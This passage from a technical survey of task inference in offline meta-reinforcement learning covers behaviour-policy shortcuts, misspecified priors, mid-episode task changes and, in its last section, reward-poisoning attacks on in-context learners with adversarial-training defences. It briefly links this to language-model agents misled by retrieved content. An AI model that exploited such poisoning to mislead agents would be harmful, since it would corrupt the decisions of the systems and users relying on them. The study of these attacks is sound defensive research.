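β / (‖z₁ − z₂‖ⁿ + ε) if they come from different tasks.

The first line pulls encodings of the same task together, and the second pushes encodings of different tasks apart, with ε preventing division by zero. The loss treats a difference in behaviour just like a difference in rewards. In the corridor, if each collector always walks to its own goal, an encoder that outputs only the direction of travel would do very well on this loss.

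Yuan and Lu (2022), in *Robust Task Representations for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Learning*, introduced CORRO to remove this shortcut. Its encoder reads each transition separately, because a single transition reveals less about the collector than a whole trajectory does, and then combines the results. The loss is

−log [exp S(z, z′) / Σ exp S(z, z*)],

where S measures similarity, and z and z′ are the encodings of two transitions from the same task. The sum runs over z′ and a set of artificial transitions. Each of these has the same state and action as the first transition but a reward and next state that another task might have produced. The shared state and action therefore cannot help the encoder tell the first transition from its artificial versions. To make them, Yuan and Lu either train a generative model on the data from all tasks together or add random noise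 to the rewards. The second option suits only tasks that differ in their rewards.

### Penalising information about the collector

Other methods measure how much the encoding reveals about the collector and try to reduce it. They use mutual information, I(A; B), which is the amount by which knowing A reduces the uncertainty about B. The paper that introduced UNICORN, *Towards an Information Theoretic Framework of Context-Based Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2024), splits a history into the part that the collector influences directly, X_b (states and actions), and the part that shows how the environment responded, X_t (rewards and next states). For an encoding Z and the true task M, its central theorem is

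I(Z; X_t | X_b) ≤ I(Z; M) ≤ I(Z; X_t | X_b) + I(Z; X_b).

The term on the left is information from the environment's responses, and the last term is information from where the collector went and what it did. FOCAL's loss raises the whole right-hand side, including the last term. UNICORN concentrates on the left-hand side by training the encoder together with two networks, D and R, that predict the next state and the reward:

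‖s′ − D(s, a, z)‖² + λ (r − R(s, a, z))².

One version also adds FOCAL's loss.

The corridor shows the limits of this approach. If the collectors always walk to their own goals, R can match every recorded reward by predicting a reward at both ends, without any information from z. The left-hand side of the theorem is then zero. This is MDP ambiguity again, which a prediction loss cannot remove.

CSRO (2023) keeps FOCAL's loss and adds a penalty for information about the collector. A second network q tries to guess the encoding from a state and action, and the penalty is

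E[log q(zᵢ | sᵢ, aᵢ)] − E[log q(zⱼ | sᵢ, aᵢ)].

In the first term, the encoding comes from the same task as the state and action, and in the second it comes from a random task. If q assigns a higher probability to the matching encodings than to the random ones, the encodings must contain information about the states and actions, so the penalty rises.

ER-TRL, the method of Nakhaei, Scannell and Pajarinen (2025), in *Entropy Regularized Task Representation Learning for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, focuses on the actions. The information that an encoding and an action share in a given state is

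I(z; a | s) = H(a | s) − H(a | s, z),

where H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability. ER-TRL raises the last term, so that knowing the encoding makes the collector's actions as hard to predict as possible. It estimates this entropy with a generative adversarial network, a pair of networks in which one produces artificial data and the other tries to tell them from real data.

Both penalties can remove too much information. In the training data, the task and the collector's behaviour are correlated, so even a perfect encoding of the task reveals something about the behaviour. In the corridor, an encoding that identifies the goal also shows which way the collector probably walked. If the collectors always walk to their own goals, removing all information about the direction would remove all information about the task.

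A better target is I(Z; X_b | M), the information about the collector that remains once the task is known. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Behavior-Invariant Task Representation Learning* that this quantity is small for their method, MetaSTAR, if its prediction loss is small. However, the proof assumes that encodings from the same task stay close to a common distribution whichever policy collected the history. This assumption is already close to the conclusion.

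### Inferring the task from a model of the environment

Ma and colleagues' method, BATI, does without a learned encoder. It uses a model of the environment to find the task representation under which the observed responses are most likely. In its simplest form, such an estimate is

ẑ = the z that maximises Σ log p(r, s′ | s, a, z).

This formula does not include the collector's probability of choosing each action. With an accurate model of the corridor, every unrewarded trip to the right would correctly halve the odds of "right". Ma and colleagues report that BATI outperformed other methods on simulated robots when the histories were unlike the training data, even with considerable noise in the environment.

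Maximum likelihood still requires a model that is accurate wherever the agent goes, and a model trained on ambiguous data may predict a reward at both ends of the corridor. A single best estimate also leaves out the agent's uncertainty, for example before the first trip, when both goals fit the history equally well.

Two methods from 2026 keep the encoder but train it together with a more powerful predictive model. Nakhaei and colleagues, whose measurements showed task inference to be the largest source of error in most of their experiments, compress each state into a vector x and predict several steps ahead. The encoder and the model minimise

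Σ γʰ [‖D(x̂ₜ₊ₕ, aₜ₊ₕ, z) − xₜ₊ₕ₊₁‖² + (R(x̂ₜ₊ₕ, aₜ₊ₕ, z) − rₜ₊ₕ)²],

where the sum runs over five steps. Each prediction starts from the predicted state x̂ instead of the recorded one, so a small mistake about the task can grow from step to step and become easier to detect. In its full form, the method also has a contrastive loss.

MetaSTAR uses a transformer that reads compressed states, rewards and actions and predicts what comes next. An extra input at the end of the sequence gathers information about the task, and FOCAL's loss separates the representations of different tasks. To train the policy, MetaSTAR generates artificial experience with its model and lowers the estimated value of actions that the dataset does not support.

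Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Flow-Based Task Inference and Adaptive Correction*, change the shape of the belief instead. They note that data from several behaviour policies can make the distribution over tasks have several peaks, which a single Gaussian cannot represent. Their method, FLORA, starts with a Gaussian and passes it through a chain of invertible functions of the form

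f(z) = z + u · l(wᵀz + b),

where u, w and b are learned and l is a smooth function. The resulting belief could have one peak at each end of the corridor. This makes the belief more flexible but does not by itself stop the encoder from using the collector's behaviour as a cue.

### Histories from unfamiliar collectors

The most direct test is to give the encoder a history from a policy trained for a different task. Yuan and Lu ran this test on five families of simulated tasks, each with 20 training tasks and 20 test tasks, with five training runs per method. In the first condition, the history came from a policy trained on the test task itself, as in the training data. In the second, it came from policies saved at various stages of training on randomly chosen tasks. The table gives the average return in each condition, in that order. "With labels" is a version of PEARL whose encoder was also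 trained to predict the true task.

| Tasks | Offline PEARL | FOCAL | CORRO | With labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, unknown speed | −31.2 / −242.7 | −38.0 / −204.1 | −33.7 / −89.7 | −31.6 / −32.1 |
| Ant, unknown direction | 155.4 / 141.5 | 109.8 / 53.5 | 156.8 / 154.7 | 136.0 / 131.7 |
| Point robot, unknown goal | −5.40 / −6.74 | −6.06 / −7.34 | −5.19 / −6.39 | −4.89 / −5.84 |
| Walker, unknown physics | 259.1 / 254.7 | 225.4 / 193.3 | 301.5 / 284.0 | 232.7 / 221.2 |
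| Hopper, unknown physics | 244.0 / 236.6 | 195.6 / 199.7 | 267.6 / 268.0 | 269.2 / 251.9 |

The failure is clearest in the cheetah results. With the familiar kind of collector, all four methods performed about equally well. With unfamiliar collectors, the performance of PEARL and FOCAL collapsed, while CORRO's fell much less. The changes on the walker and hopper were small by comparison, probably because altered physics affects almost every movement, whichever collector is in control.

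The collapse also depended on which unfamiliar policy collected the history. When Yuan and Lu used random actions instead, PEARL scored −35.4 on the cheetah tasks, FOCAL −41.6 and CORRO −42.9. Random actions are much less misleading than those of a competent runner trained for the wrong speed, probably because every training dataset contains some clumsy early behaviour, so random actions do not indicate any particular speed.

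CORRO's advantage came mostly from encoding transitions one at a time. A version that contrasted only real transitions from different tasks still scored −97.6 with unfamiliar collectors. When Yuan and Lu gave FOCAL a contrastive loss like CORRO's but still had it encode whole trajectories, it scored −208.2, no better than before. Relabelling with a separate learned model for each task gave −245.3, which fits their warning that such models are unreliable on unfamiliar states and actions.

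### Histories that the agent collects itself

A deployed agent usually has to collect its own history. Qian and colleagues compared the returns from such histories with the returns from histories taken from the test task's dataset, using 30 training tasks, 10 test tasks and three training runs. The table shows three of their eight simulated environments, with the return for the dataset history first and the return for the agent's own history second. "Sparse" means the agent receives rewards only near the target.

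| Tasks | CORRO | CSRO | FOCAL | UNICORN | MetaSTAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, unknown direction | 183 / 149 | 141 / 109 | 194 / 115 | 210 / 140 | 236 / 230 |
| Cheetah, unknown speed, sparse | 260 / 216 | 169 / 137 | 242 / 196 | 238 / 212 | 296 / 260 |
| Point robot, unknown goal, sparse | 38 / 10 | 13 / 4 | 28 / 5 | 40 / 6 | 42 / 21 |

MetaSTAR lost almost none of its return on the ant tasks, while the other methods lost between about a fifth and two fifths. On the sparse point-robot tasks, it lost half and the others lost more. Some of that loss may not come from the encoder, because an agent that never comes near the goal has no reward in its history, and even perfect inference could then only rule out the places it has visited. On the cheetah tasks with rewards at every step, MetaSTAR had no advantage. It scored −60 with its own history, while FOCAL, CSRO and UNICORN scored between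 −56 and −57.

Nakhaei and colleagues also let the agent collect its own history. With three episodes to adapt, their method had the highest return, averaged over six training runs, in all nine simulated locomotion and control environments. Some leads were large. When a robot finger had to turn an object at an unknown speed, their method scored 967 and the best earlier method scored 632. On a walker with unknown friction, the scores were 564 and 539, a difference within the margin of error. Their policy takes the compressed states as input as well as the task encoding, so some of the improvement may come from better control rather than better inference.

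Wang and colleagues tested FLORA on Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks in which the positions of objects and goals vary. FLORA had the highest success rate in all eight environments, but several of its leads were tiny. On pushing an object, it succeeded in 50.1% of trials and UNICORN in 49.6%, with error margins of more than 11 points. The histories came from the test task's own dataset, so this experiment does not show whether FLORA can handle data from an unfamiliar collector.

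### Where the results disagree

The papers disagree on which earlier method is weakest. FOCAL failed badly on Yuan and Lu's cheetah tasks, but in Qian and colleagues' main comparison it did as well as CSRO and UNICORN on the same kind of task. When Qian and colleagues held out some target speeds in a separate experiment, FOCAL fell to −164 and CSRO to −223 even on the familiar range of speeds, while UNICORN scored −68. The ranking therefore seems to depend on the tasks and on who collects the history.

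FOCAL also had a higher success rate than CSRO in six of the eight environments in Wang and colleagues' experiment, and a higher rate than ER-TRL in six. For pushing, the rates were 45.6% for FOCAL, 21.0% for CSRO and 16.8% for ER-TRL. Wang and colleagues suggest that CSRO's penalty may remove structure that the tasks share. The penalties also had little chance to help, because they guard against a change of collector and the collector did not change in this test. In Nakhaei and colleagues' nine environments, agents collected their own histories, but CSRO still beat FOCAL in only four. UNICORN's prediction loss was not enough on its own either, scoring 429 on their ant tasks, compared with 804 for FOCAL and 813 for the two losses combined.

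It is also hard to say how far these methods are from an oracle, meaning an agent that is told the true task. On the cheetah tasks with unfamiliar collectors, CORRO closed about two thirds of the gap between FOCAL and the encoder trained with labels. But CORRO beat that encoder on the ant, walker and hopper, which shows that labels in training are a poor substitute for an oracle, since the agent still had to infer the task from its history when tested. None of the three papers from 2026 includes an oracle among its baselines. The closest substitute is a history from the test task's dataset, and by that measure MetaSTAR's remaining gap ranges from almost nothing on the ant tasks to half the return on the sparse point-robot tasks.

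Many of the benchmark tasks require very little inference. Suppose the cheetah's reward is minus the difference between its speed and the target. At 1 m/s it receives −1, so the target is 0 or 2 m/s. At 1.5 m/s it receives −0.5, so the target is 1 or 2 m/s. Together, these two transitions identify the target as 2 m/s, whichever policy collected them. PEARL's and FOCAL's collapse is a serious failure because the data contained plenty of evidence about the task. But a good score on these tasks does not show that an encoder could identify a task from scarce or ambiguous evidence. Dorfman and colleagues noted in 2020 that most studies used tasks in which ambiguity was not an issue.

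On harder benchmarks with sparse rewards, a poor result may reflect poor exploration as well as poor inference. In Nakhaei and colleagues' experiments on Meta-World, no method succeeded in more than 2% of trials at picking up an object and placing it at a goal. Some of their datasets contained no successful attempts, and with those even a perfect encoder might not have helped. A cleaner test would give every method the same history, collected by a policy trained for a different task but containing enough evidence to identify the current one. It would also include an agent that is told which task it faces.

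## Tasks the inference model was not trained for

An agent can misjudge its task even with a long, undistorted history if its inference model does not allow for that task. More data may then only make the agent more confident in the wrong answer.

### A task missing from the list

So far, the lander's engines have been either normal or swapped. Suppose there is a third mode in which the left engine is dead, so a test burst from it does nothing and only the wind turns the craft. Suppose also that a slight breeze turns the craft the normal way 55% of the time. As before, the craft turns the normal way 80% of the time with normal engines and 20% of the time with swapped ones. The agent knows only about the normal and swapped modes.

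Under Bayes' rule, a probability of zero for the dead engine stays at zero, so the other two modes share all the probability. In 100 test bursts, the craft turns the normal way about 55 times and the other way 45 times. Each opposite turn cancels the evidence from a normal one, which leaves ten extra normal turns. Each of these multiplies the odds that the engines are normal by 4, so the odds rise to 4¹⁰, or about a million to one.

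In general, the belief moves to the listed task with the smallest KL divergence from the true task. Here that is normal engines, at 0.16, compared with 0.30 for swapped engines. But the right action for the task with the closest predictions may be wrong for the true task. A lander that relies on its dead engine may crash, while the cautious policy would still have earned 40.

The data are still evidence of a problem, since with normal engines the chance of 55 or fewer normal turns in 100 is less than one in ten million. Bayes' rule discards this evidence when it divides by the total probability of the data under all listed tasks, because the result only compares the tasks with one another. An agent that kept track of the total could detect that none of its models explains the data well.

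Even a tiny prior probability would help. If the agent knew how a dead engine behaves and gave that possibility a prior of 1%, it would consider "dead" and "normal" equally likely after about 25 bursts on average. With a prior of one in a million, this would take about 83 bursts.

### How much reward a wrong prior loses

A small prior on the true task rescues the agent only if it has enough time. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, studied the reward lost within a fixed number of steps H. In their setting, nature draws a bandit task from a true prior P, and the agent does posterior sampling, also called Thompson sampling, with a different prior P′. Compared with the same method using P, its expected loss is at most

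2 · H² · TV(P, P′) · B,

where TV is the total variation distance and B is the largest possible difference in average reward between two actions in the same task.

The bound grows with the square of H because a longer run increases both the chance that the wrong prior changes an action and the reward that can be lost if it does. At each step, the beliefs computed from the two priors differ by at most 2 · TV on average. Posterior sampling acts on a single draw from the belief, so the wrong prior changes the action with at most this probability. Over H steps, the chance that it changes the run is at most 2H · TV, and a changed run can lose at most B per step, or BH in total.

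The theorem assumes exact Bayesian updates and a correct model of how each task produces rewards, so only the probabilities assigned to the tasks may be wrong. The version above also assumes that differences in reward are limited. Simchowitz and colleagues prove a similar result for rewards without a strict limit and extend the analysis to POMDPs.

They describe the loss as degrading gracefully because it shrinks in proportion to the error in the prior, but it can still be large over a long run. If an engine is dead in 1% of episodes and the agent's prior leaves this case out, the total variation distance is 0.01. With B = 1, the bound is 2 for a run of 10 steps and 50 for a run of 50 steps. For longer runs, the bound exceeds all the reward the agent could lose, so it guarantees nothing.

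The loss can actually grow quadratically. With many actions and a prior error much smaller than 1/H, some priors give a loss of about H² · TV/2, a quarter of the bound. For H = 100 and a TV distance of 0.001, that is about 5 of at most 100 points. The growth cannot continue indefinitely, because the loss cannot exceed the available reward and an agent that gives the true task some prior probability eventually identifies it.

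The bound is also an average over tasks. An agent whose prior leaves out the dead engine loses almost nothing in 99% of episodes and may crash in the rest. A small distance between the priors means that the missing task is rare, but we can infer little from it about the harm when that task occurs.

An agent can improve its prior by learning from earlier tasks. In a simulated bandit with six arms and ten steps per episode, Simchowitz and colleagues let one agent explore for 5,000 episodes to estimate the arms' average payoffs and the correlations between them. That agent then earned about as much reward as one with the correct prior. An agent that estimated only the averages levelled off at a much lower reward.

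### Encoders outside their training range

A context encoder performs amortised inference. It learns during training to map a history to an estimate of the task, then produces that estimate in one pass without comparing likelihoods. The output always looks like a proper belief, even though the training loss does not constrain it for tasks outside the training set. The encoder also does not compute the total probability of the history, which would drop when no known task fits. PEARL's variance shrinks with every transition, however unfamiliar. Poor predictions from VariBAD's decoder could serve as a warning, but the agent stops using the decoder after training.

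Kim, Park and colleagues (2025) examined what encoders do with unfamiliar tasks in *Task-Aware Virtual Training*. They trained a simulated four-legged robot to reach goals at distances of 0 to 1 and 2.5 to 3 from the start, then tested it at 1.75. PEARL's encoder struggled to separate the tasks at all. VariBAD's encoder and two others separated the training goals but scattered the new ones or placed them in an order that did not match their directions. The paper's plots of these encodings do not show how confident the encoders were.

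The same team measured success rates on a simulated robot arm that pushes an object to an unknown goal. In the first column of the table, training and test goals come from the same area. In the second, the agent trains on goals in the outer part of the area and is tested on goals in the inner part. In the third, it trains on the inner part and has to extrapolate to goals in the outer part. All figures are averages over five training runs.

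| Method | Same area | Outer to inner | Inner to outer |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL² | 98% | 79% | 38% |
| MAML | 94% | 78% | 55% |
| VariBAD | 88% | 83% | 65% |
| PEARL | 61% | 79% | 55% |
| AMAGO | 87% | 98% | 83% |
| TAVT | 98% | 98% | 92% |

RL² tied for the best result on familiar goals but lost the most when it had to extrapolate. When the arm only had to reach a goal, however, VariBAD did better in the unfamiliar areas, succeeding in 82% of trials in each of the two, compared with 73% in the familiar area. Some goals may be easier than others, and the agents in different columns also trained on different goals.

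TAVT, Kim and colleagues' own method, trains the policy on artificial tasks as well as real ones. It mixes the encodings of training tasks,

z = Σ αᵢ zᵢ,

with weights αᵢ that add up to one but may be negative, so that z can lie outside the range of the originals. A decoder then produces rewards and next states for the artificial task. The policy can only learn from these as well as the decoder extrapolates. On simulated robots of varying mass, errors in the predicted next states made the agent overestimate its returns, and the best results came from a blend of 10% predicted and 90% real next states. For the lander, a mixture of normal and swapped engines might resemble side engines that do nothing, but it would hardly resemble an engine that is stuck on.

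### More tasks or a wider range

Adding training tasks helps less if they all come from the same narrow range. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) describes 480 transformers trained on prediction problems, not reinforcement learning. An angle measures how far apart two tasks are. The researchers varied the number of training tasks from 4 to 2,048 and their spread from 15° to 180°. Some transformers did well within their training range but badly on tasks at 175°. Even with 2,048 training tasks, the transformers needed a spread of roughly 120° to do well at 175°.

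Nakhaei and colleagues found that more varied training environments improved success on new kinds of robot-arm task, though these remained difficult for every method. In *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning*, Seth, Shah and colleagues (2026) measured how far an agent's success rate falls when it moves to a new set of tasks. In one simulation, the agent steered a point mass to push objects together in the right combinations. When the tasks changed, its success rate fell by about 95 percentage points after training on a single assignment of objects, and by about 50 points after training on 1,000 assignments.

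When agents trained on ten sets of grid-world tasks in sequence, a little diversity helped them learn the later sets, but agents with very diverse training levelled off on new tasks while still improving on old ones. These agents kept updating their weights, so the result concerns further training rather than inference by a fixed network.

A longer list of tasks can also make inference slower. The probability of a normal turn differs by 0.6 between normal and swapped engines but by only 0.25 between normal engines and a dead one. Since the number of observations needed grows with the inverse square of this difference, ruling out a dead engine takes roughly six times as many bursts as ruling out a swap. If the agent flies cautiously in the meantime, it gives up reward in every episode, including the 99% in which both engines work.

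Engineers also cannot list everything that might go wrong. The real robot in *Beyond Domain Randomization*, for example, failed with a heavy load and on oil despite its varied training.

### Tasks that change during an episode

Training with random variation between episodes does not prepare an agent for a change during an episode. Run and Ding (2026) point out in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* that an agent may generalise well to new tasks and still fail when its task changes mid-episode, because its history then mixes evidence about the old and new tasks.

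If the lander's engines are normal for 50 test bursts and a fault then swaps them, the first 50 bursts produce about 40 normal turns and 10 opposite ones, a surplus of 30. After the fault, each burst reduces this surplus by 0.6 on average, so the agent needs another 50 bursts to return to even odds. A belief that pools all the data therefore lags for about as long as the old task lasted, and for most of that time the agent is almost certain of the wrong mode.

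Another problem with PEARL is that it draws one task vector z and keeps it for the whole episode. *OCEAN* (Ren, Zhu and colleagues, 2020), an early attempt to solve this, combines two encoders. A global encoder summarises earlier episodes of the same task, and a local recurrent encoder updates its estimate during the episode. The global encoder uses PEARL's product of Gaussians but raises each factor to the power 1/n, where n is the number of transitions. A hundred transitions, each with a variance of 1, then give a belief with a variance of 1 instead of 0.01. This avoids false certainty, but the belief no longer narrows when the agent collects more good evidence.

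Ren and colleagues tested OCEAN on simulated robots whose target speed, direction or goal changed at random times. It learned faster and reached a higher final reward than PEARL, RL² and two gradient-based methods. On a task without such changes, it did about as well as PEARL. A version of PEARL that drew a new z at every step from the same belief barely improved on the original, because the new draws added no evidence about the task.

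A simpler remedy is to keep only a window of the latest observations, but this also limits how much evidence the agent can have. The two-legged robots' 70-step window would be far too short for the earlier example of ten similar tasks, which take about 690 steps to tell apart.

Another approach is to build the possibility of a change into the belief. If the lander assumes a 0.2% chance of a switch before each burst, its belief in either mode is always at least 0.2% before the next observation. This limits how much old evidence can accumulate, so after a real switch the belief reverses in about eight bursts instead of 50. With an assumed chance of 10%, it reverses in about three, but two misleading turns in a row, which have a probability of 4%, are then enough to reverse a confident and correct belief. At 0.2%, this takes five in a row, which have a probability of 0.03%.

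Change detection estimates when the last switch happened. In the Bayesian version that *Situationally-Aware Dynamics Learning* uses, the algorithm keeps a probability for each possible time since the last change. At every step, that time either grows by one or returns to zero, and the algorithm favours the possibilities that predicted the new observation best. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *An Adaptive Deep RL Method for Non-Stationary Environments with Piecewise Stable Context*, combined this idea with a learned encoder q in a method called SeCBAD. Its belief is

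b(c) = Σ p(g | history) · q(c | last g steps),

where the sum runs over every possible number of steps g since the change. If a recent switch is likely, most of the weight falls on estimates that ignore the older data. SeCBAD outperformed earlier methods in a grid world with a moving goal and on simulated robots.

*ARCADE* (Yadav, Das and colleagues, 2025) tested change detection on a real quadrotor that dropped its payload mid-flight. Its controller plans with a learned model instead of using reinforcement learning. When it detects a likely change, it gives less weight to what it has learned so far. With a 175 g payload at 2.5 m/s, the average tracking error was 0.120 m with change detection, 0.135 m when the model updated without it, and 0.269 m with a fixed standard model. Updating the model without change detection therefore gave most of the improvement over the fixed model. But these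 averages cover the whole flight, and detection helped most just after the drop, when the version without it took longer to recover.

The clearest comparison with an oracle uses a simulated cheetah with faults much like the lander's swapped engines. In *BAPR*, Zhang, Zheng and Zhang (2026) reversed the commands to half of the cheetah's motors and changed which half every 250 steps. Their agent infers the current mode with a filter that assumes a 0.2% chance of a change per step, then reverses the affected commands again to cancel the fault. The table gives the average return over ten training runs.

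| Agent | Return with changing modes |
|---|---|
| Given the true mode | 3,422 |
| Infers the mode | 3,297 |
| Trained on all modes, no estimate | 2,287 |
| Same controller as the first two, no correction | 340 |

The inferred mode was correct 98.55% of the time, and the agent typically recognised a switch after three steps, so inference errors reduced its return by less than 4% of the oracle's. More accurate inference does not always increase the return, however. On a simulated arm, the filter raised accuracy from 51% to 81% compared with using only the latest transition, but the return did not improve. Zhang and colleagues show that a mistake about a motor has little immediate effect if the agent is hardly using that motor. The method also requires all four modes to be known in advance and reversible. A dead motor is not one of those modes, and a change of sign could not correct it.

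Forgetting old evidence is a mistake if the old task comes back, as it does for a robot that alternates between two floors. Run and Ding therefore recommend testing every memory mechanism on one case where the agent should discard old evidence and another where it should recover it. An agent that uses only recent data could pass the first test but fail the second.

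## Adversaries who corrupt the agent's data

Deliberate corruption is a particular problem for agents that infer their task. A fixed policy chooses actions from the current state alone, so falsifying rewards after deployment doesn't change what it does. An agent that infers its task treats each reward as evidence about that task, so false rewards can mislead it even though its weights stay the same.

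In the windy lander example, three normal turns raise the belief in normal engines from 0.5 to 0.985. If an attacker reverses one of the three readings, the odds are 4 × 4 × ¼ = 4 and the belief is 0.80. If the attacker reverses two, the belief is 0.20. Each reversal divides the odds by 16 because it replaces correct evidence with equally strong false evidence. With the earlier payoffs, committing to a mode is worthwhile above a belief of 0.7. One reversal therefore leaves the agent's decision unchanged, but two make it commit to the wrong mode and crash.

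Taking more readings does not help if the attacker can corrupt those too. Suppose the engines are normal and the attacker can make 40% of all readings show the reverse of the normal turn. The craft then appears to turn the normal way only 48% of the time (0.6 × 0.8), so an agent that trusts its readings tends to become more certain of the wrong mode the longer it tests.

Jun (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, analysed this weakness in ordinary bandit algorithms, which also learn from rewards while in use. An attacker who intercepts the rewards can largely control which arms the algorithm pulls, for example to promote or obstruct a medical treatment. The attacker's total effort grows only logarithmically with the number of steps, because the algorithm rarely tries the arms the attacker wants avoided once they look bad, so the attacker seldom has to act.

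### Training an agent against attackers

Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2026), in *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, studied such attacks on the Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT), which learns to predict the optimal action from a history. In their contamination model, the agent observes

r̃ = the attacker's reward with probability ε, and the true reward otherwise.

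The attacker knows the true reward, but the agent does not know whether anyone is interfering. Only true rewards count towards the agent's score, which the attacker tries to make as low as possible. The attacker maximises

−(agent's true return) − 10 · max(0, ‖Δ‖ − B),

where Δ lists how far the attack shifts the average reward of each action, ‖Δ‖ is the length of that vector, and B is the attacker's budget. The budget is "soft" because the attacker may exceed it at a price. A similar penalty limits how much the false rewards vary.

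In the main experiment, the agent chooses one of five arms to pull on each of 500 rounds. The arms' average rewards lie between 0 and 1, with noise of standard deviation 0.3, and the attacker has B = 3 and ε = 0.4. The attacker could use its whole budget to subtract 3 from the best arm's reward whenever it can. This would lower that arm's apparent average by 1.2, putting it below all the others, and an algorithm that only averages rewards would then avoid it. But the false rewards would mostly be around −2, and uncorrupted ones hardly ever fall below −1, so an agent that had learned the normal range could discount the false ones.

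To teach the agent this kind of judgement, Sasnauskas and colleagues add a phase of adversarial training after DPT's usual training. They use 200 tasks, each with its own attacker, and repeat three steps:

1. The agent plays an episode of every task while the attackers corrupt some of its rewards.
2. Each attacker uses the true rewards to adjust its attack so that the agent will earn less.
3. The agent trains on the corrupted histories to predict the action that is truly optimal.

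The agent's regret rose sharply in the first few of 20 rounds, then fell as the agent learned to recover from the attacks.

### Results on bandits

The table shows regret over 500 pulls, averaged over ten repetitions. Pulling arms at random would give a regret of about 167. In the middle column, each method faces attackers trained against that method. For the adversarially trained DPT, these attackers came from a separate training run, so the agent had not encountered them before. The random attack adds a fixed random amount to each arm's reward, within the same budget.

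| Method | No attack | Learned attack | Random attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPT | 11.5 | 59.4 | 37.2 |
| DPT with adversarial training | 13.0 | 24.2 | 38.7 |
| Thompson sampling | 8.7 | 94.3 | 34.2 |
| crUCB, designed for corrupted rewards | 15.8 | 82.5 | 31.8 |

Adversarial training raised regret by only 1.5 when there was no attack and cut it by more than half under a learned attack. If every attack were like the learned ones, the training would lower average regret if attackers were present in more than about 4% of episodes. The trained agent also coped with attackers that had trained against other algorithms, with a regret of at most 29.8.

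Adversarial training did not help against random attacks, however. One possible explanation is that the learned attacks were based on which arm was best and aimed to hide it, so the agent may have learned to treat a suspicious reward as a clue to the best arm. Random attacks offer no such clue. The experiments do not test this explanation. Training on random attacks instead was less effective against attackers trained on the original DPT. With 20% of steps open to corruption, it gave a regret of 24.3, compared with 17.1 after training on learned attacks.

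Adversarial training worked best when the arms' rewards were related. In another experiment, the rewards of ten arms depended on the same two unknown numbers, so a false reward for one arm could conflict with the rewards of the others. Under attack, the ordinary DPT had a regret of 71.4, compared with 2.5 for the adversarially trained one. Two standard algorithms for this problem, one designed to resist corruption, each had a regret of about 35.

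### Attackers that adapt

The attackers described so far applied the same change to an arm throughout an episode. Sasnauskas and colleagues also trained adaptive attackers, transformers that choose each false reward based on what the agent has done so far. The next table shows results for both kinds of attacker after training against adversarially trained agents.

| DPT's adversarial training | No attack | Non-adaptive attack | Adaptive attack |
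|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.1 | 61.6 | 97.9 |
| On non-adaptive attackers | 13.8 | 22.8 | 88.1 |
| On adaptive attackers | 21.3 | 38.0 | 37.1 |

Training on non-adaptive attackers gave almost no protection against adaptive ones. The regrets of 97.9 and 88.1 differ by much less than their margins of error, which are about 20 points each. Training on adaptive attackers reduced the regret to 37.1, but it seems to have raised the regret without an attack from 13.8 to 21.3, though the second figure has a margin of 9. It also raised the regret under non-adaptive attacks by two thirds, although Sasnauskas and colleagues call this difference quite small. An engineer therefore has to predict what kind of attacker the agent will face.

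### Results in grids and a 3D simulation

The team also tested DPT in a 5 × 5 grid with two hidden goals, one worth 1 point per step and the other worth 2. Each episode lasted 200 steps, and the attacker could raise or lower a reward by 1. Under attack, the ordinary DPT's total reward fell from 306.8 to 143.5, less than it could have collected by going straight to the 1-point goal and staying there. The adversarially trained version's total fell only from 267.4 to 242.2. Here the training reduced the reward without an attack by 13%, so it would raise the average reward only if attackers were present in more than about 29% of episodes.

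Natural policy gradient, an ordinary reinforcement learning method, was also hard to disrupt. Attackers trained against it lowered its reward from 241.7 to 228.9. But it had practised for 100 episodes in each grid before the test, whereas DPT had to find the better goal within a single episode.

One attack from the middle of training shows that a false reward can mislead the agent even when it makes the right choice look better. The attacker added 1 to the reward at the better goal, so the agent observed a reward of 3. The agent had never encountered this value in its original training, and it responded by staying in a low-reward square. After another round of training, it ignored the same attack.

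In a simulated 3D room, the agent saw only small images and had to learn which of four coloured boxes gave a reward. Under attackers trained against it, the ordinary DPT's reward fell from 110.0 to 70.2, while the adversarially trained version's reward fell from 112.7 to 104.8. Adversarial training appears not to reduce reward when there is no attack, but this is uncertain because most of these figures have margins of 15 points or more.

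### What the defence requires

Adversarial training needs the optimal action for every training example. The original DPT can learn from the actions of another trained agent instead, but Sasnauskas and colleagues point out that this might not be possible under attack. When they replaced 30% of the optimal actions in the bandit experiment with the second-best arm, regret rose from 24.2 to 41.2 under attack and from 13.0 to 25.9 without an attack. All the environments were small simulations with a few actions, and the attackers changed only rewards.

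The theoretical argument for the method relies on an equilibrium in which each attacker does as much harm as its budget allows and the agent responds as well as possible. Sasnauskas and colleagues do not prove that training reaches this equilibrium, and their results suggest that it did not. In the main bandit experiment, random attacks within the same budget caused a regret of 38.7, compared with 24.2 for the learned attacks, so 24.2 is not the agent's worst case.

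At the equilibrium, the agent would do posterior sampling with a belief that allows for the corruption. In the lander example, suppose an attacker can falsify 20% of the readings and always makes them point to the wrong mode. The agent then observes a normal turn 64% of the time with normal engines and 36% of the time with swapped ones. Each normal turn should multiply the odds of normal engines by 0.64/0.36 ≈ 1.8 instead of 4, and three in a row should raise the belief in normal engines to 0.85 instead of 0.985.

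This correction works only if the corrupted data still differ between tasks, a condition that Sasnauskas and colleagues also state for rewards. If the attacker can falsify 37.5% of the lander's readings, it can make normal turns appear exactly half the time in both modes. The agent could then not use these readings to tell the modes apart, no matter how much training or data it had.

Sasnauskas and colleagues mention language-model agents, which they did not test, as a practical reason for this research, because external tools and retrieved documents can bring false information into such an agent's input.

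### False observations

Falsified observations can harm any policy, because the agent acts as if it were in a different state. If the agent also infers its task from its history, the false observations stay in that history and can affect its decisions long after the attack has ended.

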